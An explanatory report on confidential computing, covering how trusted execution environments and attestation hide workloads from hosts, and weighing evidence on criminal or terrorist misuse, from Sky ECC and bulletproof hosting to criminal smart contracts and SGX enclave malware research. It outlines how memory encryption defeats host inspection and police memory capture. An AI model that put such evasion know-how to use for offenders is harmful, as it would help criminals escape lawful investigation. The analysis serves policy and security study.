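# Confidential computing and criminal or terrorist misuse: the concern, the providers' answers and the evidence

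## How confidential computing hides a workload from its host

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is processing it. The processor isolates the customer's program from the rest of the machine and encrypts the program's memory, so that the company that owns the machine (the host) cannot read what the customer is doing there. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out machines of this kind, and Apple and Google run AI services on the same principle. A hospital can use these machines to keep patient records private from the host's technicians, but a criminal could also use them to hide illegal activity. How much that matters depends on how the protection works and what its limits are.

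### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Engineers sort data into three states, described in the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2020). (The consortium is an industry body, founded in 2019, whose members include AMD, Google, Huawei, Microsoft and Nvidia.) Data is at rest on a disk, in transit across a network, and in use while a program processes it. Cloud companies now routinely encrypt disks and network connections. This doesn't protect data in use, because an ordinary program can only work on readable data, so names, passwords and encryption keys lie unencrypted in memory while it runs.

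In a cloud, a workload runs in memory that belongs to the cloud company. The customer (the tenant) usually rents a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The hypervisor, the program that creates and runs the virtual machines, can normally read and write everything in them. So can anyone who controls the hypervisor, whether an employee with the right privileges or an intruder. Cloud companies respond with measures such as background checks and access audits, which Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe as administrative rather than cryptographic controls. These measures restrain people, but the hypervisor can still read and write the tenant's data.

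Homomorphic encryption closes the gap purely through mathematics, by letting a program compute on data without decrypting it. But it is slow, and by itself it gives no assurance that the right program ran. Confidential computing relies on hardware instead, so everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

The walled-off area is called a trusted execution environment, or TEE. Intel's older design, SGX, protects a single program in a type of TEE called an enclave. Developers generally had to restructure their software to fit into one. Newer designs (AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX, Arm's CCA) protect a whole rented computer, including its operating system. This is called a confidential virtual machine, and existing software runs in it largely unchanged. The protection can also extend to AI chips. Microsoft says the TEE in one Azure product spans an AMD processor and an attached Nvidia H100, including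 the H100's memory and the channel between the two.

### From launch to key release

AMD's version shows the sequence well, and Asad and colleagues document it in detail.

The tenant prepares an image, meaning the operating system and whatever else the machine needs to start, and the host copies it into memory. The image is unencrypted at this point, and ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French national cybersecurity agency, states that the host can read any secret left in it. The image therefore has to start without secrets and receive them later.

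A small separate processor on the AMD chip, the Secure Processor, generates a random encryption key for this one virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller, the circuit that data passes through on its way to the memory chips. The controller then encrypts data leaving the processor package and decrypts data returning to it. The hypervisor never holds the key, and two virtual machines started from identical images get different keys. The hardware also keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page, or 4-kilobyte block, of memory. If the hypervisor swaps in a different page or an old copy, the next access raises an error, so the host cannot give the program false data without detection.

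As the pages go in, the Secure Processor computes a measurement: a cryptographic hash of the software and settings it is loading. A hash function turns any quantity of data into a short number, in such a way that nobody can practically find two inputs with the same result. AMD's chips build the measurement up page by page, using a standard function called SHA-384:

$$D_i = \text{SHA-384}\big(D_{i-1},\ \text{SHA-384}(P_i),\ a_i,\ t_i,\ v_i\big)$$

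Here $P_i$ is the content of page number $i$, $a_i$ its address, $t_i$ its type and $v_i$ its access permissions. Each value $D_i$ is computed partly from the previous one, so the final value depends on every byte of the measured pages and on the order in which they were loaded. In a typical launch the measurement covers the firmware, the operating system's core (the kernel), the kernel's start-up options, a small bundle of start-up files and the initial state of the processor. It does not cover programs the machine fetches afterwards, unless the measured software checks them.

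Once running, the virtual machine can request an attestation from the Secure Processor, a signed report of about one kilobyte. The report contains the measurement, the firmware versions, some policy settings, such as whether the launch allowed debugging, and 64 bytes that the virtual machine chooses. The signing key derives from secrets that AMD fuses into the chip during manufacture, and AMD publishes certificates for it. The software inside the virtual machine usually puts the hash of a fresh public key in the 64 bytes, which lets a remote party confirm that its encrypted connection ends inside this particular TEE.

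The remote party then fetches AMD's certificates, verifies the certificate chain and the report's signature, and examines the contents. A valid signature shows only that a genuine AMD chip produced the report. The remote party must also compare the measurement with an expected value, which it needs to have calculated beforehand using a build process that produces the same bytes each time.

In the last step, a key service releases the decryption key for the sensitive data, which is stored encrypted on disk, only if the attestation passes. According to Microsoft's documentation, an Azure customer writes a release policy, an attestation service turns the hardware report into a signed token, and the key vault compares the token with the policy. If they match, the vault encrypts the key so that only the attested machine can decrypt it. The customer decides how strict the policy is. The policy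 in Microsoft's worked example requires a genuine AMD confidential machine that meets Azure's compliance standard, but it does not check the launch measurement, although the sample report includes one.

### One altered file

Suppose a clinic wants to analyse patient records on a rented confidential virtual machine. The machine's start-up bundle includes a settings file with the address where the program sends its results. The clinic builds the image, computes its measurement (7c1e here, though a real one has 96 characters) and tells its key service to release the records' key only to a machine with that measurement.

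A technician at the host opens the image, which is readable, adds a second address to the settings file, and starts the machine. The page with the altered file now has a different hash, so every value of $D$ from that page onwards changes, and the measurement is, say, b940. The chip signs a report containing b940, and the signature is valid because the hardware is genuine. The key service compares b940 with 7c1e and withholds the key.

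The altered program still runs inside a working TEE, but it can read only encrypted records, so the clinic has lost nothing. A clinic that wants to prevent the launch can sign the expected measurement in advance, in what AMD calls an identity block. The Secure Processor compares the expected and actual measurements at the end of loading, and the launch fails if they differ. AMD's slides mark the identity block as optional and name the guest owner, meaning the tenant, as its source. Azure also has a start-up check, and a confidential virtual machine that fails attestation does not boot (Perezvargas, 2023, *Confidential VMs on Azure*). The check confirms that the firmware is unmodified and the confidential platform is genuine, but it does not review what the tenant intends to do.

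### Who is shut out and what the host still sees

Virtualization software has always had to protect the host from its guests. Perezvargas, writing for Microsoft, says that confidential virtual machines turn this "upside-down" because they must also protect the guest from the host. According to the consortium, the parties kept out of the workload can include other applications on the server, the operating system and hypervisor, system administrators, service providers, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone else with physical access to it. Asad and colleagues add the host's monitoring agents and management systems. Other tenants on the same server are also kept out, even if they break into the hypervisor.

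Some customers want to hide their workloads from the cloud provider for reasons beyond the risk of rogue technicians. In *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing* (2021), Russinovich, Costa and colleagues at Microsoft note that some tenants doubt the provider's willingness to keep its promises "or even fear subpoenas and other legal attacks" where the cloud operates. They write that confidential computing can make workloads "opaque to the cloud provider". The opacity at issue in debates about misuse is therefore an advertised feature that lawful customers had asked for.

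The tenant's own administrators can usually still read everything in a confidential workload. The tenant may also give the host access. ANSSI points out that cloud companies often supply part of the software in a confidential virtual machine, and that a tenant who passes data to the provider's ordinary database or monitoring services is trusting the provider again. ANSSI also judges the technology too weak, because of hardware and software flaws, to stop a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted, active attack. It protects much better against routine inspection.

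Even when confidential computing works as intended, the host can still see a good deal. The table is based on descriptions of the AMD design by Asad and colleagues and by ANSSI.

| Item | What the host can learn |
|---|---|
| Initial image | All of it, because the host loads it unencrypted |
| Software fetched later | Nothing of the content, if the tenant keeps it encrypted until it is inside |
| Memory and processor state | Scrambled data at most; recent AMD chips can hide even the scrambled memory |
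| Disk and network traffic | Amounts, timing and network addresses; the content too, if the tenant neglects to encrypt it |
| Pattern of activity | When the machine calls on the hypervisor and for what kind of operation, how long that takes, and which memory pages it touches |
| Resources | Processors, memory, bandwidth and running time, since the host allocates them |

A host also keeps ordinary rental records, such as those of the account and payments. These records, along with addresses, timing and data volumes, are metadata, which is information about use rather than content.

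A host can read the code in a tenant's initial image, but ANSSI notes that the tenant can start with a minimal, unencrypted program that fetches the rest from encrypted storage. The host can then read only that first program.

The host still schedules the virtual machine, supplies its memory and can pause or end it at any moment. None of the designs is intended to prevent this.

### Three arrangements

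The same hardware supports quite different relationships, depending on who chooses the software and who checks it.

In an *open rental*, the tenant loads whatever it likes. Examples are Amazon's EC2 instances with SEV-SNP, Google's Confidential VMs and Azure's confidential virtual machines, which run on AMD or Intel processors and, in one series, also have Nvidia H100s. The tenant checks the attestation. AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* tells customers to use the launch measurement to confirm that they are on genuine AMD hardware with the expected boot code. Azure lets customers set key-release rules like the clinic's. The host has no list of acceptable programs to compare the measurement against.

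In a *published service*, the company operating the service chooses the software, and members of the public supply only data. *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, gives the example of an AI chat service that people consult about health or money. The company that owns the AI model releases the model's key only to TEEs with the agreed code. Before sending any data, the user's app checks that the attested code matches an entry in a transparency log, a public, append-only record of released software. Apple's Private Cloud Compute applies the same idea to requests that need larger models than a phone can run.

 

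Apple's post introducing the system, *Private Cloud Compute*, sets the aim of extending the phone's privacy guarantees to the cloud. Apple's central promise, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison in *11th June 2024* (2024), is that its devices will send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software. Google's Private AI Compute runs key services on AMD's TEEs, InfoQ (2025) reported, and Google issues credentials to a server only after comparing its attestation with internal reference values. Azure offers a confidential version of the Whisper speech-recognition model.

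ANSSI argues that any "confidential service" stays under the provider's control and that users can never meaningfully attest it. That seems fair where the provider checks its own servers against its own private list. Apple tries to meet the objection by making its list public, so outsiders can at least examine the software that the phone will accept.

In a *shared analysis*, data owners who do not trust one another agree on the code that will process their combined data. Google's Confidential Space is the main example, and Microsoft lists "clean room" solutions for Azure. Google's *Secure shared data in use with Confidential Space* is a tutorial in which two fictional banks, Primus and Secundus, want to find their common customers without exchanging customer lists. Primus writes the program and Secundus runs it. Each bank encrypts its list and sets its own condition for releasing the key.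 Primus's condition identifies the approved program by name, which is safe enough because Primus controls where the program is stored. Secundus requires the hash of the version it audited, because Primus could later attach the same name to a different program. The program outputs the four names that appear on both lists.

Each bank has made what can be called a software approval, a decision by a named party that software with a given measurement may run, receive keys or handle data. The conditions can cover more than software. Later in the tutorial, Secundus's contract for access to Primus's data expires, and Primus changes its condition to admit only a third bank's account. When Secundus runs the same program again, the run fails.

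These arrangements can overlap. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space overview* describes the product as a tool both for joint analysis and for companies that want to give their own customers stronger privacy. A tenant can also build a published service on an open rental, even if the host has not reviewed the code.

### Whom attestation serves

In each arrangement, the party that checks the attestation is protecting its own data or model. The Linux kernel documentation's *Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)* describes sending the measurement to the guest owner, who may wait for it before handing over confidential information. The exchange it describes does not include the host or the police.

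According to Russinovich and colleagues, secure chips traditionally protected the company offering a service on a device from misuse by others. Microsoft's Pluton, for example, began in the Xbox One, a games console whose users might want to tamper with it. Confidential computing instead uses such chips to protect third parties from whoever holds the machine. The mathematics also allows a host or a regulator to demand an attestation, and the providers' main answer to worries about misuse starts from that possibility.

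The attestation report, though, identifies the software by a hash. Asad and colleagues describe this measurement as "identity, not behavior". The chip will measure an image that contains a hidden backdoor and sign the result as it would for any other image, so the checker needs another source to learn what the software does.

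## The misuse argument and which crimes would benefit

A cloud company that rents out a confidential virtual machine knows who pays for it and how hard it works, but cannot read what it is doing. The worry about misuse follows from that. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. Offenders need computers that someone else hosts.
2. Hosts and investigators now catch or deter some offenders by inspecting what is on those computers.
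3. Confidential computing removes that inspection.
4. Offenders have no substitute that works as well.

If all four hold, misuse should rise. How much it rises depends on the product of several quantities. For one type of crime, let $N$ be the number of criminal operations, $h$ the share that run on rented machines, $i$ the share of those that inspection now stops, $r$ the share of that inspection that the technology removes, and $s$ the share of affected offenders who had no equally good way to escape it. The number of extra operations that survive is

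$$\Delta = N \times h \times i \times r \times s$$

In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 operations rent machines, and inspection stops 5% of those, or 30. Confidential computing removes nine-tenths of that inspection, so 27 of the 30 are no longer stopped by it. Two-thirds of those 27 would have escaped some other way, so the real increase is 9. If inspection stopped only one operation in a thousand, the increase would be well below one, however good the encryption. The formula also leaves out crimes that nobody could commit before, which must be considered separately.

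### Who needs a rented computer

Many crimes don't require offenders to run a server. Two people planning an attack need phones and a messaging app, and the app's owner already runs the servers. According to Europol's *Growing number of data requests and complex legal landscape among key challenges*, over half of criminal investigations now include a cross-border request for electronic evidence, but the examples it gives are texts, emails and messages in apps. The figure is good evidence that technology companies hold a lot of what police want, but poor evidence that offenders rent servers.

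Rented servers matter more to offenders who serve many people or attack many targets, since they need bandwidth and machines that stay on. Sky ECC, a subscription app for encrypted messaging that ran on modified phones, is a well-documented example. *The future of data-driven investigations in light of the Sky ECC operation* (Oerlemans and Royer, 2023) reports about 170,000 users and some three million messages a day. Sky Global, the company behind the app, supplied the phones and ran the service from the United States and Canada, using servers at the hosting company OVH in Roubaix, France. Attackers also rent servers. In May 2026 Dutch investigators seized more than 800 servers, which The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe* links to NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that floods websites with traffic until they go offline.

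So the premise holds for organised, outward-facing operations, but mostly not for small groups who only need to talk. This excludes a good deal of terrorist planning, though not running a propaganda site.

### What hosts and investigators inspect now

A host can use the hypervisor to examine an ordinary virtual machine from outside while it runs, a technique called virtual machine introspection. *Cloud Forensics* (2013) explains that the examiner can watch its processor registers, memory, disk and network, and carry out a forensic analysis without altering the machine.

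Google runs a commercial version. According to Google Cloud's *VM Threat Detection overview*, the scanner is built into the hypervisor and reads each supported machine's memory without pausing the machine, first just after it is created and then every 30 minutes. The scanner compares hashes of running programs with those of known cryptocurrency-mining software, and searches memory for patterns such as the constants used in mining calculations. It also checks for tampering with the kernel. A separate process copies the disk at least once a day and looks for known malware. Nothing has to be installed inside the machine, so malware there has little opportunity to interfere.

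The scanner's alerts go to the customer, so it supports the inspection premise less strongly than it appears to. It is meant for companies whose machines an intruder has taken over, perhaps to mine currency at the company's expense. When Google launched it in 2022, it was an opt-in service for premium customers, according to Google Cloud's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*. It is now on by default for them, but they can turn it off. A criminal who rents a machine is the customer, so he would receive the warning about his own software. The scanner also works by recognising known programs, and it has no signature for a stolen customer database or a list of targets.

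Other hosts say they do not look inside customers' machines at all. OVHcloud's *Forensics*, a guide for customers who have had a security incident, states that the company has no access to a customer's machine and that its cloud software has no feature for copying the memory of a running one. It recommends that customers capture the memory with a tool run inside the machine, though they can copy the disk from outside. If a host never reads its tenants' memory, confidential computing does not take away any routine inspection of it.

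Targeted inspection by police is different, and the best evidence for this is the Sky ECC case. Oerlemans and Royer reconstruct the operation from Dutch and Belgian court records. In late 2018 the Dutch and Belgian authorities asked France to copy the servers at OVH so they could learn how Sky Global had set them up. In June 2019 French police tapped the traffic of two servers for three days. Most of it was encrypted, but investigators could read the subject lines of some group calls and the participants' user codes. Dutch technicians then worked out how to copy the working memory of one server without taking the server offline, in order to look for encryption keys or passwords that would open the connection between the phones and the servers.

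A second technique placed the police between the two ends of that connection and decrypted the messages. From December 2020 until about 9 March 2021, investigators intercepted roughly a billion messages, and they had decrypted at least half of them within the first month. Two years later Belgium counted 526 cases against 2,961 suspects. (Defence lawyers still contest the operation. Leiden University (2025) reported on a document that, in their view, proves that the Netherlands took part in the hack.)

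Investigators value a server's memory for the same reasons when the hosting company won't cooperate. *Hardware-Based Methods for Memory Acquisition*, a thesis held by Delft University of Technology, starts from this case and notes that memory can reveal active processes and encryption keys.

Routine inspection of content therefore catches few offenders, at least judging by these two hosts' own documentation. But when police single out a server that thousands of criminals depend on, inspecting its contents can help a great deal. In the formula, $i$ is probably tiny for most rented machines and large for a handful of very important ones, a difference that an average over all crimes would hide.

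### What memory encryption takes away

Google's scanner does not cover confidential virtual machines because, according to its documentation, their encryption makes scanning impossible. Google also said in its launch post that the service never processes memory from confidential machines. The scanner also leaves out machines with Arm-based processors and cannot scan disks encrypted with keys that the customer supplies or manages, so its gaps extend to some tenants who don't use confidential computing.

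Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *TETD*, a paper on Intel's TDX presented at the USENIX Security conference, write that hardware protection of memory and processor state "inevitably hinders" legitimate management of virtual machines, including introspection. They say the same of AMD's and Arm's designs. This also affects the tenant, who has no safe place, inside or outside a confidential virtual machine, from which to examine its operating system if an intruder takes it over.

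There are two known repairs, and both put the inspector inside the machine. AMD's hardware lets a tenant divide a virtual machine into four privilege levels, which *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, numbers from 0 (the most privileged) to 3. Earlier researchers, Schwarz and Rossow, placed an inspection program at a higher level than the operating system, from where it could read everything below. Wang and colleagues object that this makes the most privileged software a single point of failure. Their design for Intel's chips instead gives the inspection program its own virtual processor and its own region of memory:

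- While the program sleeps, the hypervisor has that region blocked, so a corrupted operating system cannot touch it.
- To run an inspection, the hypervisor suspends everything else in the machine, unblocks the region and starts the program.
- The program can read the rest of the machine's memory, while the rest of the machine cannot read the program's.

In their benchmarks the design slowed the machine by between 0.1% and 6.8%, so the slowdown from inspection within a TEE looks acceptable. The design can help an honest company catch an intruder, but it does not help a host that suspects its tenant. The tenant chooses the inspection program, decides what it may read and builds it into the image before launch, so a criminal tenant would leave it out. The hypervisor only manages memory and processors on request, and never receives the program's findings. A host could in principle refuse to run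 any machine whose measurement lacked an approved inspection program, but that would be a form of software approval, with the same difficulties in deciding who approves what.

Sky ECC is the clearest case for taking the concern seriously. If its servers had run in confidential virtual machines, the copied memory would have been encrypted and the keys in it unreadable. The police could still have tapped the traffic, with the same meagre results as in 2019, attacked the phones, or tried to break the hardware protection, which ANSSI considers too weak to stop a determined administrator. One of these might have worked, but the route the police actually took would have been closed, or at least much harder.

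Confidential computing can prevent the service operator, as well as the host, from seeing what users are doing. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, point out that a TEE can conceal the user's intent, the input, the program and the output, or any combination of them. An ordinary AI company can search its logs for a user who is planning an attack. If the company runs its model in a TEE and keeps no readable logs, it cannot read anyone's conversations, including that user's. The offender only has to use the same private service as millions of other people, without renting a machine or loading any software.

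Police and policymakers in Europe have started to look at this. On 8 September 2026 the European Commission's science service published the Joint Research Centre's *How emerging privacy technologies could reshape law enforcement* (2026), which announces a study with Europol, the EU's police agency. It describes the study as assessing the opportunities and challenges of technologies "like AI and encrypted computing". This wording suggests that the study treats encrypted computing as a possible help to police as well as an obstacle, and the "could" in the title suggests that the effects lie at least partly in the future. "Encrypted computing" can also include homomorphic encryption, so the study may not be about TEEs alone. The announcement shows that Europol considers the subject worth studying, but it is not evidence that criminals have taken up the technology.

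### What offenders can use instead

Ordinary encryption already hides stored files and messages in transit. End-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and recipient hold the keys, stops service providers from reading content, "rendering warrants for lawful access unserviceable", according to a Europol threat assessment quoted in TechRadar's *Europol doesn't only want an encryption backdoor, but also your metadata*. The same complaint could easily be made about confidential computing. It adds to what ordinary encryption offers when a server has to work on readable data, or when people who distrust each other want proof of what the server is running.

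The table sorts crimes on that basis. "New capability" means offenders could do something they could not do before, "cheaper" means they could do something already possible with less money, effort or risk, and "no gain" means an existing substitute is about as good.

| Use | Substitutes today | What confidential computing might add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal content open to the public | Complicit hosts | Nothing that hides the content from visitors | No gain |
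| Illegal content shared in a closed group | Encrypted files, self-hosting | Searching and sorting on the server, out of the host's sight | Cheaper |
| Servers that direct attacks | Complicit hosts, servers that keep no records | Protection of keys and contacts if police reach the running machine | Cheaper |
| Messaging services for criminals | Sound end-to-end encryption | Protection of keys on the server; proof of what the server runs | Cheaper, with a possible new capability |
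| Unmoderated AI | Open-weight models on the user's own computer | Larger models without buying the hardware | Cheaper for large models, otherwise no gain |
| Bargains enforced by code | Reputation, middlemen, contracts on public blockchains | Secret terms and trustworthy reports of outside events | Possible new capability |

**Illegal content.** Encrypting memory does not protect a public website that hosts illegal content. Police, victims and members of the public can see the material and report the address, and the host can switch the machine off without reading its memory. Members of a closed group can already hide the contents of files from the host by encrypting them before upload and sharing the keys among themselves, but the server then cannot search or sort the files. A TEE would let the server do this while keeping the contents hidden from the host, so I expect some groups would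 find one useful.

**Servers that direct attacks** are usually found through their traffic. Victims see where the attack comes from, and the host can see addresses and volumes even with confidential computing. The technology would help the attackers later, once police had reached a running machine and wanted the keys and contacts in its memory. There are already lawful, ordinary ways to leave little behind on a server. Windscribe, a VPN provider, says it keeps no logs and runs its servers from memory alone, which loses its contents when the power goes. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch authorities allegedly seize VPN server without a warrant* (2026) reports the company's claim that Dutch authorities took one such server in February 2026. The article also notes that investigators can counter this design by keeping the machine powered on and copying its memory. Memory encryption would defeat that countermeasure,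 which gives attackers a real advantage over using a memory-only server.

The usual alternative is a host that does not care what its customers do. Stark Industries, the company behind the 800 Dutch servers, had changed its name and moved its operations to a new Dutch firm, and The Next Web says those operations continued on the same physical machines. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that this lasted until 18 May 2026, when investigators arrested two men and searched three businesses and two data centres. Customers then received a message that their data was gone. Complicit hosts are evidently available but unreliable. A large, reputable cloud would be more reliable, but it would also act on complaints about attack traffic, and it can end a tenancy without knowing what is in memory.

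**Messaging services for criminals.** Sky ECC's weak point was data in a server's memory that helped police decrypt its traffic. A service with sound end-to-end encryption keeps much less of use to police in its servers' memory. Confidential computing is therefore a second line of defence for a competent operator, but it may protect a careless one from a mistake that would otherwise let police read the messages. Because criminals make many mistakes, that protection matters more than it might seem.

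Confidential computing might give criminals a new ability to verify how a phone service's server handles their messages. Buyers of these services now have to trust the seller, and they have sometimes been badly wrong. The FBI, for example, secretly ran one such network, ANOM. With attestation, a phone could check that the server runs a published program that keeps no copies of messages. However, someone the buyers trust would have to review that program, and the software on the phone would need the same scrutiny because a backdoor there would bypass the server.

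Demand for unmoderated AI is probably real. Digital Watch's *Europol’s IOCTA 2026 shows growing cyber threats across Europe’s digital landscape* infers from Europol's latest threat assessment that AI is making fraud more convincing and easier to carry out on a large scale. But a fraudster who wants a model without a provider watching can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run it at home. No host sees the prompts, and the user can remove many of the built-in refusals. Renting a confidential machine with a powerful AI chip would let the same person run a larger model without buying the hardware. So would renting an ordinary machine, but its host could see the prompts if it chose to look.

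Confidential computing does not let a tenant load a company's closed model and remove its safeguards, because the owner releases the model's key only to agreed code. Long-running agents and very large AI workloads raise separate problems, because a home computer cannot replace rented servers for them.

### Bargains between criminals

Criminal use of smart contracts is the strongest candidate for a new capability, and the idea is older than most confidential cloud products. A smart contract is a program that pays out money automatically when its conditions are met. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. In *The Ring of Gyges*, Juels, Kosba and Shi (2016) asked what would happen if criminals wrote such contracts.

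Criminals who do business with strangers can't go to court if they are cheated. The buyer of a stolen document may pay and receive nothing, or the seller may hand it over and never be paid. They rely instead on reputation, middlemen or meetings in person, all of which police can infiltrate. Juels and colleagues designed contracts that are "commission-fair", which means roughly that either the crime is carried out and the perpetrator is paid, or neither happens. The contracts covered the sale of secret documents, the theft of private cryptographic keys, and a broad class of physical crimes that includes arson and murder. They tested the contracts on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs smart contracts, and found them practical, or likely to become so once the programming language gained some planned extensions.

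The document and key contracts use cryptography to prove that the goods are genuine before payment. Physical crimes are harder to verify because a blockchain cannot detect events in the physical world. Juels and colleagues showed that an authenticated data feed, a service that certifies facts taken from outside sources, could supply the missing evidence. Juels discussed the connection to TEEs in Epicenter's *Authenticated Data Feeds and Criminal Smart Contracts*, an interview about both criminal contracts and Town Crier, a data feed that uses a TEE's hardware isolation. The isolation is meant to ensure that nobody alters the report between the source and the contract.

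*The ring of Gyges* (2017), a blog summary of the paper, stresses another advantage for criminals, who can set up the contract and take no further part. Police then have fewer messages to intercept and no middleman to recruit as an informant.

The document and key contracts do not need confidential computing, and data feeds can work without special hardware if users trust whoever runs them. A TEE could add secrecy, which blockchains do not provide by themselves, as Allen and colleagues note. Without it, investigators can also see an offer of money for a crime. But a TEE's host can turn it off, so a criminal who wanted both secrecy and permanence would have to combine it with a blockchain, probably across several hosts, and get all of it right without being able to ask for help in public.

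Ten years after the original paper, Allen and colleagues (with Juels as one of the two editors) still list rogue smart contracts, now driven by AI, under the heading "Future Risk". They call working out which of these threats are realistic a research imperative. That rogue contracts are still a future risk after a decade is some evidence that practical obstacles, such as finding partners and writing code without errors, have held them back as well as the problem of trust, but it does not prove that no one will build them. A substitute is harder to name here than in any of the other cases, and the harm could include murder, so a low probability is not enough reason to dismiss the risk.

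### What lawful users would lose

The benefits and risks of confidential computing both come from preventing the host from looking into a machine. If the host could look inside to find a criminal, so could a dishonest employee, an intruder or a foreign government with power over the host.

Adams, Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing and Privacy*, a Future of Privacy Forum report, describe who uses the technology and why. Medical researchers need large, detailed sets of patient records to train AI models. Removing identifying details, the usual way to protect patients, makes it harder to study rare diseases or detect bias. The University of California, San Francisco hosts a platform where outside developers' models can work with clinical data, with the data, the model and the processing each in a separate TEE. Adams and colleagues note that the records remain identifiable;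 the benefit is more control over who and what can access them.

In banking, confidential computing helps to catch criminals. American banks spend an estimated $25 billion a year complying with money-laundering rules, and a large bank may analyse billions of transactions a day. Many banks send customer data to specialist companies whose AI models look for suspicious patterns, and rely on contracts to prevent misuse of the data. Swift, the network through which banks send payment messages, is among those starting to use confidential computing for such models. A rule that made TEEs less available would make some of this detection harder.

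Lawful users also have worse substitutes than offenders. A hospital cannot move to a complicit host or put patient records on a machine in somebody's flat. If confidential machines disappeared, it would go back to contracts and stripped-down data, or would not do the research. A fraud gang would mostly carry on as it does now. This favours keeping the technology available, but the comparison is between typical users, and a single serious attack could outweigh a lot of ordinary convenience.

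The dual-use tension also varies across the three ways people use TEEs. The hospital and banking examples are close to shared analysis, where several parties check the program. The concern about criminal servers is mainly about open rental, where only the tenant checks it. Restricting only open rental would preserve much of the medical and financial benefit, but it would affect tenants with lawful secrets, including those whom Russinovich and colleagues describe as fearing subpoenas. Adams and colleagues list law enforcement access among the questions that remain "largely untested".

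## Evidence of criminal and terrorist use

Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the agency's yearly assessment of cybercrime, does not mention confidential computing. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) lists the tools that terrorists used in 2025 to avoid detection, and TEEs are not on the list. Neither report contains a confirmed case of an offender using this kind of hardware to hide. A case could still appear in a national court file or a security company's report without having reached Europol.

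The rest of the evidence is indirect. Researchers have built malicious programs that run in enclaves, which shows that such programs can work on the machines they tested, but not that any criminal uses them. Police cases about encrypted phones and complicit hosting providers show how offenders behave when a server holds their secrets, but as far as anyone has reported, those servers did not have encrypted memory.

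### What offenders used in 2025

Criminals still rent servers from hosts that ignore complaints and court requests, a service Europol calls bullet-proof hosting. A server may be leased through several intermediaries in different countries, so a police request may reach one of them instead of the host, or arrive after the data has gone. Offenders also use chains of VPN servers, the Tor anonymity network, and hijacked or rented home internet connections. Some fraudsters buy virtual desktops, which are remote computers they fully control and can use without limits.

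Some criminal networks have stopped using hosting companies and now run their own hardware. According to Europol, this lets them bypass identity checks and keeps the data on their servers away from police. Their move away from hosts is weak evidence of demand for confidential computing. A confidential machine would protect their data but not their identity, because the cloud company that rents it out still records who pays. Offenders who own their servers also have no host to hide data from.

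European authorities' complaints about encryption are mostly about messages and devices. The European Commission, citing recent studies, says around 70% of popular chat platforms offer end-to-end encryption and consumer devices increasingly encrypt their whole disks by default. It has commissioned experts to advise by 2026 on technical ways for police to gain lawful access. Europol's *The blueprint of criminal opportunism*, about the EU's most threatening criminal networks, also highlights encrypted communication.

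Terrorists used similar tools. Europol names end-to-end encrypted apps, secure email, VPNs, the dark web, portable operating systems and, increasingly, decentralised services, which appeal to extremists because nobody can remove all the content at once. Some jihadists also frequently reformatted their devices and installed and deleted apps. Few attackers would have needed a server. Member states reported 45 completed, failed or foiled attacks in 2025. Lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks, nine of them with a bladed weapon.

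One Belgian case suggests how confidential computing could help terrorists avoid detection. In September 2025, two young men linked to Islamic State's ideology tried to make explosives for an attack on a prominent public figure, and their internet searches exposed them. Europol also reports that extremists used AI applications for preliminary research on attacks. If the two men had asked a private AI service that keeps no readable logs, their questions might not have exposed them, although the service could have refused to answer.

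The closest real case of attackers hiding behind isolation involves ordinary virtual machines, which don't need the special hardware that confidential computing requires. CybersecAsia's *Attackers exploit hidden virtual machines to evade detection, maintain network persistence* (2025) describes a group that, from July 2025, abused a Windows virtualization feature to run malware inside lightweight virtual machines on its victims' computers. This helped the group keep long-term access to their networks. Attackers will evidently hide in an isolated area if the victim's computer already has one.

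### The dispute over malware in enclaves

By 2013, two years before Intel launched SGX, researchers were worried that malware could hide in enclaves. The reassuring answer was that enclaves suit malware poorly because they cannot open files or use the network by themselves. An enclave must go through the ordinary program that loaded it, so an analyst who studies that program should learn what the enclave can do.

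Schwarz, Weiser and Gruss of Graz University of Technology tested that answer in *Practical Enclave Malware with Intel SGX* (2019). They considered a harmless program, such as a game or a messaging app, that depends on an enclave from an untrustworthy supplier. SGX protects the enclave from the program but not the program from the enclave. They showed that a malicious enclave could exploit this to take over the program and act with its privileges. Their demonstration created a file and displayed a ransom message. The attack took 20.8 seconds on average, did not depend on a bug in the program, and bypassed several standard defences.

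Schwarz and colleagues explain why Intel's signing rules would not have stopped the attack. Intel approved the keys developers used to sign enclaves but did not inspect each enclave, and a student had told the researchers that such a key was easy to get. An attacker could also distribute a harmless-looking enclave that fetched its malicious code later, or break into an honest supplier. A newer version of SGX lets enclaves start without Intel's involvement.

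Crăciun, Felber and colleagues demonstrated an attack through a software supplier in *Malware in the SGX supply chain* (2019). Developers may build an enclave and sign it in separate steps, and simple malware that exploits the gap can make SGX's integrity protection practically worthless. The researchers tested two repairs, one that uses SGX itself and one that uses a smart contract, and found the overhead of both acceptable. Because the victims are an honest developer and its customers, the attack bears more on how far people can trust signed software than on whether criminals can hide their own.

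The antivirus company Symantec conceded in *Dispelling Myths Around SGX Malware* that malicious code will eventually get into enclaves, but denied that this creates undetectable malware. Its researchers built a Windows version of the Graz demonstration. They argue that malicious code can sit unread in an enclave but has to break out to do harm, and that Symantec's existing products recognise the break-out technique. The post promotes those products and gives no detection rates. Its main argument is still good, because malware cannot encrypt files without accessing them. But Schwarz and colleagues also made the point that nobody can read the enclave to discover what the malware is for until the attacker triggers it, and Symantec's products do not address this.

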